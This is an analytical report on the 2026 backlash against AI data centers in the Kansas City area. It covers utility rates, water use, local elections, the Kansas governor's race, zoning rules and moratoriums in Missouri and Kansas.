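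In August, Campbell said he expected most residential customers' rates to rise no faster than inflation over the next several years, but that Missouri West's might rise faster for five years as new plants opened. He expected the full benefits from large customers to come later. On this schedule, Missouri West's households would pay more now in the hope of smaller increases in the 2030s, which depend on the data centers staying.

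As another concession in the rate case, Evergy offered to give customers 65% of any profit it makes between rate cases above the return that regulators allow. Shareholders would keep the other 35%. Hearings in the separate rate case for Missouri Metro, which serves Kansas City itself, are scheduled to begin on October 5.

### Why Independence is different

Evergy's terms don't cover the Nebius campus, which will be in the territory of the city-owned Independence Power & Light. Independence's city council, not the state commission, sets that utility's prices, so council members would have to bargain hard with a company they expect to bring in up to $30 million a year in utility revenue.

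Nebius is also much larger relative to the local system. Its opponents say the campus would use eight times as much energy as all of Independence. Evergy's five signed data center contracts equal less than a quarter of its peak demand. If a customer fails, Evergy can spread the loss over a much larger business or make its shareholders absorb some of it. Independence Power & Light has no shareholders, so its customers or the city would have to cover any loss that Nebius didn't.

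The $30 million is a clue to how the city expects to supply the campus. Independence has around 50,000 households. If each used the 1,005 kilowatt-hours a month that Evergy treats as typical in Missouri West, together they would use about 600 million kilowatt-hours a year. Eight times that is 4.8 billion. At that volume, $30 million is about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the power costs to generate.

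So the $30 million is probably a fee or margin that the city would earn on top of the cost of the power, which Nebius would pay separately. That would be sensible for residents. The city would earn less than it would by selling power at a normal markup, but residents would not have to pay for building or buying a power system many times the size of the city's own.

Residents' financial risk depends on the contract with Nebius. If Nebius buys its power directly from a generator and pays the city only for delivery, the generator loses the most if the campus closes. If the city signs a long-term power purchase on Nebius's behalf, the city must keep paying for that power even if Nebius stops paying. The city would then need minimum-bill and collateral requirements at least as strict as Evergy's, and probably stricter, because Nebius borrows heavily.

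### Water use

Water use varies much more than power use because it depends on how a data center cools its servers. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center that produced 100 megawatts of heat and removed all of it by evaporation would use roughly 940,000 gallons a day, about as much as 3,000 households.

Each building on Google's Hunt Midwest campus could use nearly that much water. The cooling towers work by evaporation, and the first building has 105 megawatts for its computers. This is a rough estimate for a building running at full power. Actual use would be lower when some servers were idle or cool air removed part of the heat, but the towers would also need some extra water to flush out minerals.

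The Nebius campus is at the other extreme and would use 3,200 gallons a day, according to its opponents. Evaporative cooling would take millions of gallons a day, so Nebius must be planning to circulate the same liquid through a closed system and cool it with air. This saves water but usually takes more electricity, especially in hot weather. A city that pushed every developer toward closed systems would reduce demand on its water supply and slightly increase demand on the power grid.

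Kansas City draws its water from the Missouri River, so treatment plants and pipes are likely to limit use more than the supply of raw water does. Evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot afternoons, when residents are also watering their lawns, and a utility has to size its equipment for those days. The zoning rules require a developer to show that the utilities have enough capacity, but residents could still pay more if the water department enlarged a plant or a main for a data center and recovered the cost through everyone's rates. A water contract like Evergy's, with a minimum bill based on the water a developer reserves, would reduce that risk.

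## Did voters force the change?

In Independence, voters replaced supporters of the Nebius data center, and the new council then restricted other projects. The effect of elections is less clear elsewhere in the Kansas City area. No Kansas City council member has lost a seat over data centers, and voters don't elect Port KC's leaders. Cindy Holscher called for a halt five months before she won the Kansas governor's race.

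### How three supporters of Nebius lost their seats

The Independence council approved the Nebius tax breaks 5–2 in March 2026, according to Axios' *A data center is driving Independence's mayoral race* (2026). The school district, the chamber of commerce and many local labor leaders backed the project. More than 45 people spoke against it at one meeting, according to KCUR's *Independence says residents can't force a public vote* (2026).

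Opponents first tried to put the tax breaks on the ballot. They needed about 3,700 signatures within 30 days, but the city said its charter didn't allow a petition on this subject. The charter lets voters reject an ordinance by referendum unless it takes effect immediately, and the city said ordinances related to contracts do. Rachel Gonzalez, a leader of the petition group, argued that the exception was for emergency measures and that the council had not passed the Nebius ordinance as one. If the city was right, residents could probably never force a vote on a bond-financed tax break, because every such deal depends on contracts.

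The city did not certify the petition, and residents sued to force certification, according to KSHB's *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district* (2026). A Jackson County judge ruled against them later in March, and their next chance to respond was the April 7 election.

The ballot that day covered the mayor's office and two at-large council seats, according to KCUR's *Independence voter guide* (2026). Jared Fears, who had voted for the tax breaks, lost his at-large seat. Bridget McCandless, who had also voted for them, ran for mayor instead of seeking re-election to the other at-large seat, and lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that their seats went to Jackie Dorman, who opposed the data center, and Cody Atkinson, who campaigned on accountability.

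Kevin King, a former union leader who had never held elected office, beat McCandless with roughly 60% of the vote. King also supported building the data center, but he thought residents should have had a vote on it, according to KCUR's *New Independence mayor wants more transparency after data center fight* (2026). His victory is therefore better evidence of anger at how the council acted than of opposition to the data center.

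The result surprised some people because McCandless had easily beaten King in the February primary. Her share of the vote barely changed, from 42.6% in February, according to Axios, to about 40% in April. But more than a third of the February vote had gone to candidates other than her and King, and King seems to have picked up most of their supporters. The March vote may have pushed some of them toward him, though they had already chosen someone else over McCandless in February.

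John Perkins, the third member to lose his seat, was not on the April ballot because his term ran until June 2028. Residents of his district filed a recall petition in April. It accused him of failing to represent them, be transparent or press for an independent environmental study, according to KSHB's *Independence residents seek to recall Councilman John Perkins*. On September 1, 68% of voters chose to remove him. He was the first council member in the city's history to lose a recall, according to KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026).

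Only 1,650 people voted. The district has about 14,250 registered voters, according to Bradshaw in *Recall election for Independence Councilman John Perkins held Tuesday*, so turnout was below 12%. About 1,120 people, or 8% of registered voters, were enough to remove Perkins. He complained to KSHB that a recall needs support from only 8% of registered voters to reach the ballot and doesn't require "a real cause."

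The low turnout makes the recall a poor measure of what the whole district thought. But it may worry other council members more than a high turnout would have, because it shows that a small number of determined opponents can end a member's career. The Facebook group Stop the AI Data Center in Independence had more than 100,000 members, about as many people as live in the city, so many of them must live elsewhere and could not have voted.

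The recall's supporters had other complaints. Palmer reports in *What comes next after Independence voters recall Councilman John Perkins* that McKenna Cobb, who organized the recall, said people kept bringing up roads and bridges when she knocked on their doors. She wanted the council to take care of the district's basic needs before serving "big, billion-dollar entities." A council member with a better record on roads might have kept his or her seat after casting the same vote on Nebius.

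These defeats did not stop the project, which was under construction by September, but they did change the council. Nebius's supporters had five of the seven votes in March and at most three after the April election, so they were no longer a majority when the council adopted its moratorium in July. Because the moratorium exempted Nebius, the old council might have adopted it too.

Officials in other suburbs reacted differently. Liberty's leaders approved the Metrobloks tax breaks on March 23, KCUR reported, two weeks before anyone in Independence lost a seat. Edgerton's council approved its data center in July, when the April results were well known.

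### How far data centers decided the Kansas governor's race

Holscher and her Republican opponent, Senate President Ty Masterson, both supported Senate Bill 98, the 2025 law that created the state's sales tax break, KSHB reported. She publicly changed her position on June 8, 2026, when her campaign published *Sen. Cindy Holscher Calls for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). She wanted to halt new AI data centers until Kansas had stronger safeguards, citing rising utility costs and water shortages in places that had recently built them. She did not rule out tax incentives but wanted to limit them to developers that protected consumers and invested in the state.

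Holscher says she changed her mind by listening at the 80 or so town halls she held over a year. Data centers were "coming up over and over again," she said in Kansas Press Association's *The AI data center push has roiled Kansas politics* (2026). Her explanation is plausible, but she would also have learned from those complaints which position would win votes. Her campaign pointed out in June that she was the only Democrat in the race to call for a moratorium.

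Masterson kept supporting the tax break and opposed a statewide moratorium. But at an August forum he said data centers should be rejected if they didn't pay their way on energy or if they used too much water, according to States Newsroom's *Kansas gubernatorial candidates questioned on property tax, data centers, goals* (2026). He wanted local communities to make the final decisions, and he said the United States could not afford to lose a "cold war with China over AI technology." The candidates agreed that data centers should pay for their own power but disagreed about whether to stop new ones while the state wrote the rules.

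The August primaries gave mixed evidence of the issue's effect on voters. Holscher won the Democratic primary with 48.8%, ten points ahead of Ethan Corson, according to the Kansas Secretary of State's *2026 Primary Election Official Vote Totals* (2026). The moratorium may have helped her, but her campaign was already calling her the frontrunner when she announced it. Masterson won the Republican primary with 43.2% even though his opponents attacked him over the tax break, according to LeBeau's *United in Opposition* (2026). Several Republicans in that race wanted a moratorium, so they may have split the vote against data centers.

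Holscher won in November by 50.3% to 49.7%, a lead of a little more than 7,000 votes, according to Inquisitr's *Cindy Holscher defeats Ty Masterson for Kansas governor, AP projects* (2026). Masterson would have won if fewer than 4,000 of her voters had chosen him instead. Data centers could easily have changed that many votes, but so could almost any other issue in the campaign.

There is no direct evidence that data centers decided the governor's race that Republican Masterson lost, according to *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race* (Gibbs, 2026). Building the Future, the pro-data center political committee, reportedly spent $1.5 million on his behalf. That was a small part of his support, since the Republican Governors Association spent $19 million on advertising.

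A national swing toward Democrats is at least as good an explanation. Kansas also elected Adam Hamilton, the first Democrat to win a US Senate race there since 1932, and voted out its Republican attorney general, Kris Kobach (Hanna 2026, *It's official*). Hamilton and Holscher both won through large margins in Johnson County. Holscher broke a 60-year pattern in which the governor's office changed parties whenever the incumbent retired or reached the term limit, but Hamilton ended the Democrats' even longer Senate losing streak on the same day.

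Comparing the Democrats' results county by county would be a better test. If the data center issue won Holscher votes, she should have done better relative to Hamilton in Leavenworth and Miami counties, where residents were fighting specific projects, than elsewhere.

### Opposition in both parties

Republicans were objecting to data centers well before the midterms. In October 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican U.S. senator from Missouri, said data centers should pay for any grid expansion they needed, according to KRPS's *As more data centers come to Missouri* (2025). That month Cindy O'Laughlin, the Republican leader of the state senate, called his concerns about utility costs "misleading." Hawley said she had told him to stop asking questions, and he replied, "Not a chance," according to his Senate office's *Hawley Doubles Down on Data Center Concerns in Response to State Legislator* (2025).

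A year later Hawley went from asking data centers to pay more to calling for a nationwide moratorium on building them. Keegan reported the call on November 12, nine days after the midterms and the same day the Kansas City council rejected the downtown tower. The elections may have influenced how far he went, but they can't explain why he took up the issue.

Rural opposition began even earlier. In October 2024, the aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, a town of 3,000 people about 40 minutes from Kansas City, unanimously refused to rezone land for a 500-acre campus, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns* (2026). The refusal did not stop Port KC from approving Project Mica and Project Kestrel the following summer.

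Officials in Leavenworth County, Kansas, changed course within about a week. A motion to extend the county's 90-day moratorium failed on August 5, 2026, but the commission then decided to reconsider a hold lasting until newly elected commissioners took office in January, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center*. About 100 opponents of a proposed campus near Tonganoxie filled a county planning meeting that month, according to KCUR's *To stop a massive data center from moving in* (2026). The county leans Republican. Rebecca Davis, a leader of the campaign, switched her registration from Democrat to Republican to vote in the governor's primary, LeBeau reported.

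Farm groups have joined in more recently. The Kansas Livestock Association has pledged to support legislation restricting new data centers, according to *Kansas livestock producers and Leavenworth County seek to rein in data center* (Kaminski, 2026). In Missouri, the state Farm Bureau's president has discussed with Hawley how to balance development against protecting farmland, according to *Missouri Farm Bureau President* (RFD-TV). Their concern about land and water differs from the climate and labor concerns behind KC Data Center Watchdog, and ranchers who want restrictions would not necessarily support a ban.

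Democrats are divided as well. KRPS reported that progressives in St. Louis who oppose data centers on environmental grounds disagree with unions such as the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members could build and maintain the facilities. For a Democratic mayor like Quinton Lucas, a pause therefore pleases some allies and angers others. The building trades council promised to oppose any moratorium, so his position carried political risk.

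### What the polls measured

Polls support the general claim that data centers are unpopular, but they provide little evidence about Kansas City. There appears to be no published poll of the metro area's residents on a pause or a ban.

The most relevant state survey is Kansas Speaks, which Fort Hays State University conducts every year. It uses a representative sample of residents and added questions about data centers in 2026, according to *New Kansas speaks survey* (Michael Smith, 2026), a column by a political scientist who advises on the survey. *Annual Kansas Speaks survey shows distrust in politics* (Sherman Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 survey found most Kansans are wary of data centers. People can be wary of data centers without wanting to halt them, so this finding doesn't show that most Kansans supported Holscher's moratorium.

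Residents also differ from voters. Among residents surveyed in Kansas Speaks, 33% approved of Donald Trump. In *Kansas General Election 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,092 likely voters on October 26–29 with a margin of error of 2.8 points, 46% approved of "the job Donald Trump is doing as President." The surveys may have worded the question differently, but the gap is a reason not to treat the views of all residents as those of the electorate. Half of the likely voters also rated the American economy as poor, which could have helped Holscher even without any mention of data centers.

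Nationally, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026). That figure includes both supporters and opponents of data centers, and it concerns a different office from the one Holscher won. Local ballot measures are clearer evidence because people were voting on data centers alone. Of 41 such measures in 10 states, 40 led to restrictions.

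A Gallup poll found that seven in 10 Americans oppose data centers near where they live, LeBeau reported. Someone who opposes a data center nearby could still be happy for Google to build one on farmland at the other end of the metro area.

Kansas City's leaders have mostly had to judge public opinion from the people who contacted them. None of the letters the city received about the downtown tower supported it, Higginbotham reported. Before the January zoning vote, council member Eric Bunch cited residents' emails and said the city still had to make sure people had a say, according to Construction Owners' *Kansas City tightens zoning rules for data centers*. Even if organized campaigns produced many of these messages, they show that opponents were far more motivated than supporters, which may matter more to a politician than how many people are on each side.

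### Why the leaders changed position

Kansas City tightened its zoning before any local official had lost a seat over data centers, so elections did not start the shift. The stronger demands for a halt came later.

| Change | When | Election results by then | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City council adopts zoning rules | January 2026 | None | Residents' messages and the need to hear them | Construction Owners |
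| Sean Smith proposes a Jackson County pause | April 2026 | Fears and McCandless had lost | Public concern and time to write rules | Boone |
| Holscher calls for a statewide moratorium | June 2026 | The same | Utility bills, water and local benefits | Cindy Holscher's campaign |
| Lucas's call for a citywide pause reported | November 2026 | The recall and the midterms as well | More research and community engagement | Higginbotham |
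| Port KC reports no projects under consideration | November 2026 | The same | A measured approach and public opinion | Higginbotham |

This sequence fits the idea that election losses made other politicians more cautious. The evidence is fairly good in Jackson County, where Smith proposed the pause soon after the Independence election and cited public concern. Boone saw that concern in the election results. But April was also a practical time for Smith to act because no developer had an application pending.

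Fear of losing office explains less about Lucas, because Kansas City limits mayors to two consecutive terms and his second ends in 2027. He could still want another office, and he needs votes from council members, some of whom can run again. Port KC's Jon Stephens isn't elected. The mayor appoints the agency's board, so voters could pressure Port KC only through City Hall.

Worry about power bills began before the election defeats. Hawley raised it in October 2025 and Lucas in December, and Holscher put energy costs in the title of her June announcement. But by then, Evergy's large-load tariffs were already supposed to protect other customers. Masterson treated the Kansas tariff as a reason to let data centers continue. Holscher asked for a halt anyway, which suggests she didn't trust the existing protections or that bills were only part of her reason. Evergy Missouri West's latest request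 for higher rates came on November 3, 2026, too late to explain anything except perhaps the final statements from Lucas and Port KC.

Secrecy and tax breaks are the best-supported causes in Independence. King agreed with McCandless that Nebius should build and still beat her, and the recall petition accused Perkins of a lack of transparency. The city's refusal to allow a public vote probably made the problem worse by turning a complaint about one deal into one about how the council treated residents. Lucas's request for more community engagement also suggests that he saw a problem with how the city had made decisions.

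Better tax terms might not have been enough, though. In Osawatomie, Kansas, the mayor expected a proposed 500-megawatt data center to pay the city nearly $22 million a year in property tax, seven times what it now collects from everyone. Attendance at council meetings still grew from about 50 people to more than 200, LeBeau reported, and the council moved the meetings to a school gym. The site was near homes and a state mental hospital, and one of the leading opponents lived 75 yards away.

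Another possible explanation, less flattering to the leaders, is that they already had the projects they most wanted. Port KC had approved Google's two campuses and Kestrel by August 2025. By late 2026, Lucas could ask for a pause without risking that investment, and the pauses in Jackson County and Independence exempted approved projects. No leader has given this reason, but a politician would have little to gain from doing so.

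The existing approvals explain the limits of the new position better than its timing. The largest deals were already approved when Lucas welcomed the Lambda data center in October 2025, and in December he still expected more hyperscale projects. Something else must have changed his mind over the following year, though the approvals probably made the change easier for him.

Public pressure is the most likely additional cause. Residents were already writing, speaking at meetings and joining campaigns in December, and by November three officials in a neighboring city had lost their seats because of the same anger. Stephens acknowledged the pressure when he called public opinion "very important." Neither his words nor Port KC's lack of projects under consideration shows whether he had come to share residents' concerns or still wanted data centers but thought it unwise to approve another.

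## What the restrictions stop and what they let through

The Kansas City council gained the final say over large data centers in January 2026. Since then it appears to have rejected only one, a downtown tower of about 141,000 square feet. Golden Plains, Project Mica and Project Kestrel, which public bodies backed before 2026, could together have more than 60 times as much floor space. Across the metro area, the new restrictions mostly affect projects that developers have not yet proposed.

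### Kansas City's zoning ordinance

Until January, the city's zoning code put data centers in the same category as radio and television studios. Ordinance 251031 moved data centers into the industrial group and created separate sections for them and for what the city calls large format uses, according to tldrgov's *Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee* (2026).

The ordinance classifies data centers over 500,000 square feet as large format uses, along with big warehouses and factories. KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning* describes what developers can do in each kind of zoning district.

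| District | Under 500,000 square feet | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, residential, neighborhood and retail | Needs rezoning or a special use permit | Needs rezoning or a special use permit |
| Downtown | Needs a special use permit and can't fill the ground floor | Not allowed |
| Heavy business and commercial | Allowed | Needs a special use permit |
| Manufacturing and master-planned | Allowed, with noise and distance rules | Allowed, with noise and distance rules |

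KCUR describes the special use permit as a general requirement for smaller data centers, so one that is allowed in a commercial district may not be approved automatically. Hyperscale developers can still build in manufacturing districts, but only after public review. Residents can comment on the development plan, and the council makes the final decision on most data centers.

The old rules were a little stricter than "by right" implies. Since March 2024, some communications businesses of 8,000 to 40,000 square feet had needed a special use permit, and larger ones an approved development plan, according to the copy of the city code in Zoneomics' *USE REGULATIONS*. The council adopted those limits when it opened more districts to such businesses, so the limits may not have applied in industrial areas that already allowed these businesses.

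The 2024 code also kept these businesses off the ground floor of some buildings near a street. A data center can now take up to half of that floor, so the new rule may be looser for some downtown buildings. The code also has the Board of Zoning Adjustment decide special use permits, so the council may not vote on every smaller data center.

The standards for large format uses address effects on neighbors. The December 2025 draft, as UMKC described it, required a traffic study and prohibited noise, vibration, odors, dust and stray light that people could detect beyond the property line. It also required buffers between homes and loading bays, outdoor storage or mechanical equipment. Buildings within 100 feet of a residential or downtown district had to meet extra design standards. The committee revised the ordinance before passing it, so some of these details may have changed.

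A ban on any detectable noise is very strict for a building full of cooling fans. But the ban could be hard to enforce unless the city also sets a decibel limit, because a developer and a neighbor can disagree about what they hear.

Smart Cities Dive reported that larger data centers also need letters from the city's water utility and Evergy confirming that the utilities have the capacity and intend to serve them. But according to the city's summary on SpeakEasy KCMO, the requirement covers all data centers and large format uses, and developers must meet it when they apply.

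For a few years, these letters could delay more projects than the location rules do, because Evergy expects a new gas plant to take five to seven years. But Evergy has little reason to refuse a customer it can supply.

Residents had asked for more, including limits on water and energy use, environmental impact assessments and annual reports. City planner Jennifer Reinhardt told the committee in December 2025 that later amendments would deal with those requests, UMKC reported. The council does not appear to have passed any of those amendments by early December 2026.

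### What the 500,000-square-foot line misses

The city's first draft, published in June 2025, set the threshold for an industrial building at 300,000 square feet, according to SpeakEasy KCMO. If the city measures each building separately, Mica and Kestrel could have counted as large format uses under the draft but would not under the final ordinance. KCUR gives Google's and Meta's Northland data centers as examples of large format uses, which suggests that the city measures whole projects. In that case, the final ordinance's higher threshold would make little difference to a hyperscale campus.

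Floor area is also a poor measure of power use. The Metrobloks campus in Liberty would fit 150 megawatts into 568,800 square feet. At that density, a data center just under Kansas City's floor-area threshold could draw about 130 megawatts, well above the 75 megawatts at which Evergy's large-load terms begin. Independence requires council approval above five megawatts, which a building of about 19,000 square feet could reach at the same density. A power threshold would better address complaints about electricity, although floor area is a reasonable basis for deciding how far a building should be from homes.

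Developers opposed the ordinance while the city was drafting it. Aaron Schmidt of Hunt Midwest, the company that owned Kestrel's site, told the plan commission in October 2025 that the text needed more work and might make it harder to attract investors. Jim McClure, speaking for several developers, noted that the draft no longer allowed data centers in low-density residential (R-80) districts but still allowed mines and large radio towers, according to UMKC's *This Week at City Hall* (2025). The city could fix that inconsistency by restricting mines too.

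### The tower at 934 Central Street

Revitalization Unlimited, a Miami developer, proposed a 384-foot data center in the Quality Hill neighborhood downtown. Most of its 20 stories would have held computers, with a coffee shop and some retail on the ground floor, according to a news report quoted in *Kansas City Rejects Downtown Data Center Amid Activist Outcry* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). The Western Newspaper Union Building, which joined the National Register of Historic Places in 2003, occupies the site. The news report dates the building to the 1920s, but an Axios summary in *Proposed Downtown Kansas City Data Center Quickly Defeated?!?* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) gives its age as 126 years.

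The tower, at about 141,000 square feet, was in the only size class the ordinance allows downtown. Its shops may have been meant to satisfy the ground-floor rule. At Metrobloks' power density, it would have drawn about 37 megawatts, a quarter as much as the Liberty campus. So the proposal did not obviously violate the written standards and was fairly small for a new data center, but it still needed officials' approval.

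The developer's plans for the old building made residents suspicious. Flores reported in July that Revitalization Unlimited, after proposing to replace the building, worked with a Georgia organization to attach a preservation easement to it. Such an easement is a permanent agreement not to make certain changes to a historic building, so it seems to conflict with a plan to tear the building down.

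Residents worried that the proposal was a way to win tax incentives. An owner who donates an easement can sometimes claim a federal tax deduction based on the development value given up, and a plausible plan for a 20-story tower could raise that value. This explains the suspicion but doesn't prove that the developer had that aim. The council's refusal would make it harder to value the site as if a tower could be built there.

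The plan commission voted against the application on August 5 (Ledonne and Bradley, 2026, *KCMO City Plan Commission votes to deny application*). More than 50 residents came to the meeting, and the city received more than 400 letters against the project over the summer. One writer called the project "an absolutely dystopian idea," according to a New York Times report excerpted in *NYT Celebrates Downtown Kansas City Data Tower Resistance* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). Another thought the data center bubble was about to pop.

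Keegan reported that the council unanimously rejected the application 99 days later, on November 12. It is unclear why a data center in the smaller class went to the council, but it may have needed a development plan or rezoning as well as a special use permit.

The city might have been able to refuse the tower without the new ordinance, because the 2024 code already required a development plan for some communications businesses of 40,000 square feet or more. A hyperscale proposal in a manufacturing district would be a much better test of what the council is willing to reject under the new rules.

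### Where the pauses apply

Jackson County legislators lengthened their moratorium from 120 to 180 days before passing it in June, to allow more time to evaluate long-term effects (Tony's Kansas City, *Jackson County Moratorium Against Data Centers Moves Forward*, 2026). Independence unanimously adopted its own pause two weeks later, though opponents of data centers wished it went further (Palmer, *‘A good start’*, 2026).

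Smaller places have also adopted moratoriums. Oak Grove, a city in eastern Jackson County, had adopted a one-year moratorium by August 8 (Bradshaw, 2026, *'Just to give us a say'*). In October, Pettis County, well east of the metro area, halted data center development pending several studies, including one on economic development (Shiner, 2026, *Pettis County Commission places moratorium on data centers*).

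On the Kansas side, Leavenworth County passed a 90-day moratorium on data centers by 3–2 in May (Ground News, *Leavenworth County commissioners pass 90-day moratorium on data centers*, 2026). A motion to extend it through January failed by the same margin (The Mirror, *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote*, 2026).

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Area covered | Exemptions | Expiry | Source |
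|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavenworth County, Kansas | May 13 | 90 days | Unincorporated land | Unclear | Expired in August | Ground News; The Mirror |
| Jackson County | June 22 | 180 days | Unincorporated land | Approved projects | About December 19 | Kaut |
| Independence | July 6 | 180 days | Land within the city | Approved projects, including Nebius | About January 2, 2027 | Palmer |
| Oak Grove | By August 8 | One year | Probably the whole city | Unclear | Summer 2027 | Bradshaw |
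| Pettis County | October 15 | Until studies are complete | The county | Unclear | No date set | Shiner |

The expiry dates for Jackson County and Independence are correct only if both pauses took effect on the day of the vote. Neither government appears to have extended its pause by December 5. If Jackson County does nothing in the next two weeks, it could have to start processing applications again under its old rules.

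The county's pause doesn't apply inside city limits, so each city has to decide for itself whether to restrict data centers. Oak Grove closed the gap within its borders less than seven weeks after the county acted. In Blue Springs, another city in eastern Jackson County, a resident was pushing in August for a public vote on future proposals, which would give voters a veto without banning data centers.

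There is no clear sign that either 180-day pause stopped a pending application. Sean Smith proposed the county's pause when no developer had an application pending. The Independence council kept considering the Patmos lease during its own moratorium, presumably because that proposal was already under discussion. The pauses could still have discouraged developers from applying, but a developer that chose another site would leave little public evidence.

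### What happens when a pause ends before the rules are ready

Leavenworth County had neither a moratorium nor new rules for almost four months. Its moratorium expired in August, and its commissioners approved permanent regulations on December 2. According to *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (Kaminski, 2026), the rules create a new zoning district, set maximum sound levels and add requirements for power plants. They also require a decommissioning plan, under which the owner of a closed data center must remove the above-ground equipment and restore the site, though some roads and built-in infrastructure may stay.

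The new rules do not apply retroactively to Project Bluestem, the project residents were most worried about, though its developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, can choose to follow them. Bluestem is a 1,100-acre data center and power plant proposed near Tonganoxie. A longer moratorium might have helped the county apply the rules to it, depending on when Cloverleaf filed its application.

The county still has some leverage. The planning commission is due to hold a zoning hearing on the site the week after the rules passed, and Cloverleaf could agree to follow the rules to improve its chances of approval. Three of the five county commissioners will leave in January. Two of them, Mike Stieben and Mike Smith, voted to extend the moratorium, and their replacements could be tougher or easier on the project.

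Jackson County risks a similar gap. Its moratorium ordinance tasks legislators with "developing a long-term policy and accompanying County Code provisions," including stronger public notice requirements, according to the text quoted by Tony's Kansas City. Those requirements could fix the county's 1,000-foot notice rule. But legislators were still collecting residents' views in October, Gamboa reported, and no final ordinance seems to have followed.

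Independence is further along because its council adopted the five-megawatt approval rule in October, and that rule will remain when the moratorium ends. The rule lets the council refuse a project but doesn't settle what the developer must offer in return for approval, so opponents still have to persuade the council each time.

Douglas County, Kansas, which includes Lawrence, has no moratorium, but its officials say data centers are in a "de facto pause" until the county has rules for them, according to the Journal-World's *No moratorium but no green light*. Planning staff had worked on those rules for more than 20 months without completing a draft. Kansas City had also lacked specific rules, which made data centers easier to build there because the code placed them in an existing category. Douglas County is relying on its lack of rules to keep them out. That may work, but a developer could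 argue that its project fits a use the county already allows.

### Which approved projects can continue

The largest approvals in Kansas City predate the 2026 ordinance. In 2021, KCUR reported 5.5 million square feet for Golden Plains. Meta's original data center accounts for about 1 million of that, and the remaining 4.5 million or so is about 32 times the size of the rejected tower.

Zoning changes usually don't affect plans a city has already approved. American courts often protect an owner who has relied on a valid approval and started substantial work, and cities tend to write exemptions to avoid lawsuits. Kansas City's 2024 rules for gas stations included an exemption that let the city issue permits under plans it had already approved, according to Zoneomics. The city probably treats older data center plans similarly, although a developer that substantially changed its plan might have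 to follow the new rules.

Google can therefore keep building Mica and its Hunt Midwest campus, and Nebius can keep building in Independence. Kestrel's status is less certain because Port KC approved its bonds, but bond approval is separate from zoning approval. If the developer did not have an approved development plan before January 15, the project may need to go through the new process. The council could then impose conditions on the largest project in the metro area, even though the council did not grant its tax break.

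The ordinance does not limit Port KC's power to offer tax breaks, and it does not create the citywide pause that Higginbotham reported Lucas wanted. A developer with a suitable manufacturing site, a utility letter and enough council votes could still win approval for a new hyperscale campus.

### Whether developers move to the next town

Developers can legally move to a neighboring town, and several large data centers are proposed just across the state line. But the best-known proposals are poor evidence that Missouri's pauses caused developers to move. Planning commissioners in Kansas City, Kansas, voted 4–2 for a $12.6 billion data center in May 2025, more than a year before Jackson County acted. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the project would occupy a 550-acre business park near the Kansas Speedway.

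Bluestem also came before the Missouri pauses. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that opponents held a community meeting about it in April 2026. Kansas City's ordinance was three months old by then, but a developer would probably need longer than that to find 1,100 acres and plan a data center with its own power plant.

Conditions in Kansas better explain some of these projects. Stieben said data centers would not have come to Tonganoxie or Kansas without Senate Bill 98, the law that created the state's sales tax exemption. That overstates the case, because developers also need power and land, but the law did give them a reason to look at Kansas before Missouri had restricted anything. He also suggested that they "prey" on rural areas because land is cheap and regulations are few. If he is right about the regulations, the places that take longest to write rules should expect the most interest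 from developers.

A developer that has already bought land, arranged for power or paid for studies may find it hard to move, and a new site could put it at the back of Evergy's queue. Developers still comparing sites have much less to lose, so any displacement should show up first in new inquiries, not in projects that have already reached a planning commission. Evergy, which receives requests from both states, could compare where developers asked to build before and after the pauses.

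More places are also adopting restrictions. In November, voters in Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa approved some form of temporary ban on data centers, Kaminski reported. These cities are small and most are far from Kansas City, so their bans do little to keep data centers out of the metro area. De Soto and Edgerton have both continued to approve or advance projects, so for now a developer that loses a vote in Kansas City could still try nearby.

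### What state law allows

Local governments in Kansas have clear authority to regulate land use. Kingman County's *Resolution No. 2026-R9* (2026) cites state statutes as the basis for suspending data center applications on unincorporated land while the county reviews its rules. In Missouri, Jackson County, Independence and Oak Grove have used similar powers. A court could still rule against a measure, especially if a government kept extending a temporary halt without making progress on permanent rules.

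Local governments control land use, but they don't control state tax breaks or Evergy's prices. A Kansas county can refuse to rezone a site, but if it approves a data center that qualifies under Senate Bill 98, it can't collect the local sales tax that the state has waived.

Kansas might add statewide rules in 2027, though nobody had proposed any by early December, according to Kaminski. Governor-elect Cindy Holscher's proposed moratorium would be the broadest, since it would stop developers from moving to another Kansas town. The Kansas Livestock Association, which has about 5,600 members, wants narrower legislation. It supports protections for neighboring landowners, adequately funded decommissioning plans, and compliance with state water laws.

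The association's position is a compromise. Its legislative affairs director, Aaron Popelka, said some members saw data centers as a chance to sell land and make money, while others worried about their livelihoods. Legislation along these lines could make data centers less disruptive to people nearby without much reducing the number built. The legislature could also limit local bans, so statewide rules might not be stricter than current city and county rules.

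### The objection that zoning doesn't reduce demand

Architect Justin Murray warned that Kansas City's ordinance could send developers elsewhere without reducing demand, and called it "shortsighted, poorly defined, and unlikely to achieve its intended goals." He is right that one city's zoning code does not change how much computing power AI companies want.

Pew Research Center figures that the New York Times cited support him. They show more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States and more than 1,500 in development as of the spring. Losing one tower in Quality Hill barely changes that total. If the same servers go to another city, they may use as much electricity there, or more if the local equipment is less efficient.

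But if the ordinance drives developers elsewhere, as Murray predicts, Kansas City should use less energy and water than it otherwise would have. His other prediction, that the ordinance will fail to reduce consumption, is consistent with this only if he means consumption across the country. Most of the ordinance addresses local effects anyway. Moving a data center farther from homes can reduce noise for residents even if people use just as much computing power.

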